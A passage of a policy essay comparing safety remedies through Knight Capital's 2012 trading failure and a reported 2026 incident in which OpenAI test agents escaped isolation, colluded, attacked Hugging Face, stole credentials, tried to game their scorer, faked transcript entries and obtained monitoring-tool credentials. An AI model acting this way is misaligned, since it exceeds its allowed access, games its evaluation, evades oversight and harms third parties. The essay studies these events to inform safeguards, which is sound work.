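A report on an earlier accident might have been more useful. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks kept using data from a weekend test after the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could also send bad orders. A regulator who had received a report might have asked that question, but might also have thought the loss too small to pursue.

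A use ban would have prevented the loss only if it had outlawed automated order routing. Such a ban would have had a serious drawback, since automation makes trading faster and somewhat cheaper for investors. Interpretability is irrelevant here because engineers could already read the program.

The most useful remedy, the SEC's market access rule, was already law. Adopted in November 2010, it requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders that exceed pre-set capital limits, and to review those controls regularly. The chief executive must also certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. Knight's compliance staff concluded that the firm satisfied the rule without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed a certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" to comply, and did not notice that the rule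 required him to certify that the controls themselves complied.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). The firm had a regulator with real powers and a rule aimed at this danger, but the rule relied on Knight to judge its own controls. The new laws on frontier AI have a similar weakness where they let developers write their own safety frameworks.

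By a rough calculation, a working limit might have prevented most of Knight's loss. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The positions totaled $6.65 billion, or about $2.5 million a second if they built up evenly, so the account would have passed its limit in less than a second. Even a $100 million limit would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds, and the loss, if proportional, would have been about $7 million.

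### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The 2026 incident began as a test of how well AI models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of tasks called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. The two main accounts, both published on 26 August, are OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research wrote the METR report after six days at OpenAI's offices.

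About 1,200 agents found one another through a shared service that supplied them with software, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers, collected passwords and downloaded four private collections of its code. METR estimates that about 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on the publicly available model GPT-5.6 Sol, but with its filters against hacking switched off.

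The agents seem to have been trying to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from those 198. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online, but METR, which read their messages and reasoning, thinks they mainly wanted to find out how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers by cheating, but they wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check their method. If they had known that it would not, they might have handed in the cheated answers and left Hugging Face alone.

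Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That is somewhat reassuring, but many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway, while a few refused.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests before the attack:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission.
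- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and decided that the test could continue.
- On 5 July, after the shared service crashed, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents were online again the next day.

The leaders who handled the July response either did not know about the message board or did not understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) interprets OpenAI's report as an admission that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

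Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the break-in three days later. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, almost eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. The alert concerned activity inside OpenAI's systems. Staff began to stop the tests five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents took control of one of OpenAI's own computing clusters.

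OpenAI found out almost by accident that it was responsible. It asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

### What each remedy would have changed at OpenAI

A legal duty to report any agent that reached the internet without permission might have helped in May, because a regulator could then have asked OpenAI how it was responding. The more likely benefit is that senior staff would have had to read the report before OpenAI sent it, and would then have known about the message board in July. But this is speculative, and California's incident rule might not have covered even the break-in.

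Disclosure by the victim, Hugging Face, helped. Without it, OpenAI might have taken much longer to connect its own alert with the attack.

Outsiders have since learned a great deal, but on OpenAI's terms. The company chose which dates METR could investigate and could remove non-public information from the report. OpenAI and METR also agreed to leave out OpenAI's safeguards and its response. One reader of the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called these terms extremely restrictive and wanted the law to require investigations of serious incidents, as it does for transport accidents. METR had already proposed a milder approach, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Under that proposal, companies would log such incidents systematically, and independent researchers would ideally investigate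 the worst ones or at least review the findings.

Even complete records would have been hard to use. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so it had to leave much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the agents' work but said it could not rule them out.

Reading the agents' reasoning offered the best chance of early warning. The agents wrote openly about cheating, and OpenAI already monitored written reasoning in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company's current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI tuned the monitor to this kind of behaviour after it knew what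 had happened. A page would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and in June somebody looked at an alert and let the test continue. The same monitoring may work less well on GPT-6 Astra, whose written reasoning reveals less.

Nobody could have proved that the research model would stay within its limits. A proof about its surroundings was more realistic, but its usefulness would have depended on what engineers chose to prove. They could have proved that the agents had no direct connection to the internet, which was true, but the agents still got out because the service that supplied their software could go online. A more useful theorem would have been that nothing an agent sends can reach the outside world by any route. In trying and failing to prove that, engineers would have found the route through the service. OpenAI eventually removed the service from the test environment.

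A use ban would not have helped much. Breaking into other people's computers was already illegal, and nobody at OpenAI had chosen to do it. A ban on testing models' ability to hack would have prevented this incident, but developers would then know less about which safeguards their models need. A legislature could instead allow such tests only on computers with no route to the internet. That rule would be sensible, but it would regulate how developers test AI rather than what they use it for. OpenAI might also have broken it unknowingly, because it wrongly believed its tests were isolated.

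The table compares the remedies and adds limits and shutdown. All the effects in it are counterfactual judgements.

| Remedy | Effect in 2012 | Effect in 2026 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Little; Knight did not know about the fault | A duty to report the May events might have led OpenAI to act | Fairly high for 2012, low for 2026 |
| Interpretability | None; there was no trained model | Monitoring written reasoning would probably have raised an earlier alarm | High for 2012, moderate for 2026 |
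| Verification | A proof covering the old code would have exposed the fault; a proof of the new code would not | A proof of complete isolation would have exposed the way out; no proof about the model was possible | Moderate |
| Use bans | Only a ban on automated order routing would have worked | Only a ban on hacking tests would have worked | Fairly high |
| Limits and shutdown | A working capital limit would have prevented most of the loss | Stopping the tests in June or early July would have prevented this attack | High for 2012, moderate for 2026 |

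Confidence in shutdown is only moderate for 2026 because OpenAI might have restarted the tests later with the same weaknesses.

### Safeguards that need no forecast

Markets had tried this approach before Knight's accident. On 6 May 2010, in the flash crash, American share indices fell by 5 or 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. An automated program had been selling about $4.1 billion of futures, contracts whose value follows share prices, at a pace based on trading volume, regardless of price. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in those futures for five seconds. Their price then steadied and began to rise, although many individual shares kept falling because the pause did not cover them.

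Regulators responded with two kinds of control. Exchanges began to pause trading for five minutes in any covered share whose price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. The SEC also adopted the market access rule, which deals with bad orders before they reach an exchange. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm WilmerHale's advice to other brokers, recommends controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

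OpenAI responded similarly in 2026. It locked away the research model's weights, cut the test environment's network access and began putting two separate layers of network controls around high-risk work. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

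The 30-minute rule may be the most important of these changes, because it puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. In June, staff correctly identified the source of the alert and still let the test run. Under the new rule, they would have had to stop it if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe enough.

Limits and shutdown therefore seem to belong beside the three remedies. Disclosure and verification work mainly by helping people understand a program, whereas a capital limit works even if nobody understands it. Knight would have gained far more from a working limit, even an unproved one, than from a proof about its new code. Verification and disclosure can also support limits, since engineers can prove that a limit holds, as with the verified gates for agents, and outsiders can learn from disclosure whether a limit exists.

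### Too late, or broken too

Critics can reply that shutting a program down comes too late. In under 13 hours, OpenAI's agents went from running code on a single Hugging Face server to having administrator access across several groups of the company's machines. After the final alert, people took five and a half hours to begin shutting down the tests. If the agents had been doing something irreversible, such as releasing a dangerous design, that would have been too slow. OpenAI says it eventually wants to fully automate shutdown for severe problems.

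This objection is weaker against limits that apply in advance, since a blocked order never reaches the market. But choosing what to limit is harder for an agent than for a trading program. Strict limits also get in the way of useful work. OpenAI gave its agents the shared service because they needed software to do their tasks.

Limits and shutdown can also fail. Knight had a limit on the price of its orders, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as all 212 did. OpenAI limited the agents' network access, but they got round the restrictions. Its shutdown was also incomplete. OpenAI's staff had reported by 23 July that all work with the research model's family was shut down, but they found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July.

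Monitoring depends on accurate records, and the agents had studied how to falsify theirs. METR found faked entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, though all looked like small trials. On 19 July, agents also obtained credentials for one of OpenAI's security monitoring tools, which a more determined agent might have used to hide.

Better instructions would have reduced the problem but not removed it. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack computers outside its task. If the same reduction had applied here, about seven agents would have joined the attack instead of 700. But a single agent found the credentials that opened the way into Hugging Face and shared them with the rest.

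The usual answer is to use several independent safeguards. If two safeguards each stop 90 per cent of attempts and fail independently, only 1 per cent of attempts get past both. But as with Butler and Finelli's flight software, nobody can assume independence, particularly when the same agent is looking for weaknesses in both safeguards.

An outside inspector could at least find out whether a limit works. At Knight, they could have connected the router to a dummy exchange, fed it orders that were already complete, and checked whether anything stopped the router. At OpenAI, a hired attacker could have tried to reach the internet from inside the test environment, and tried again after every repair.
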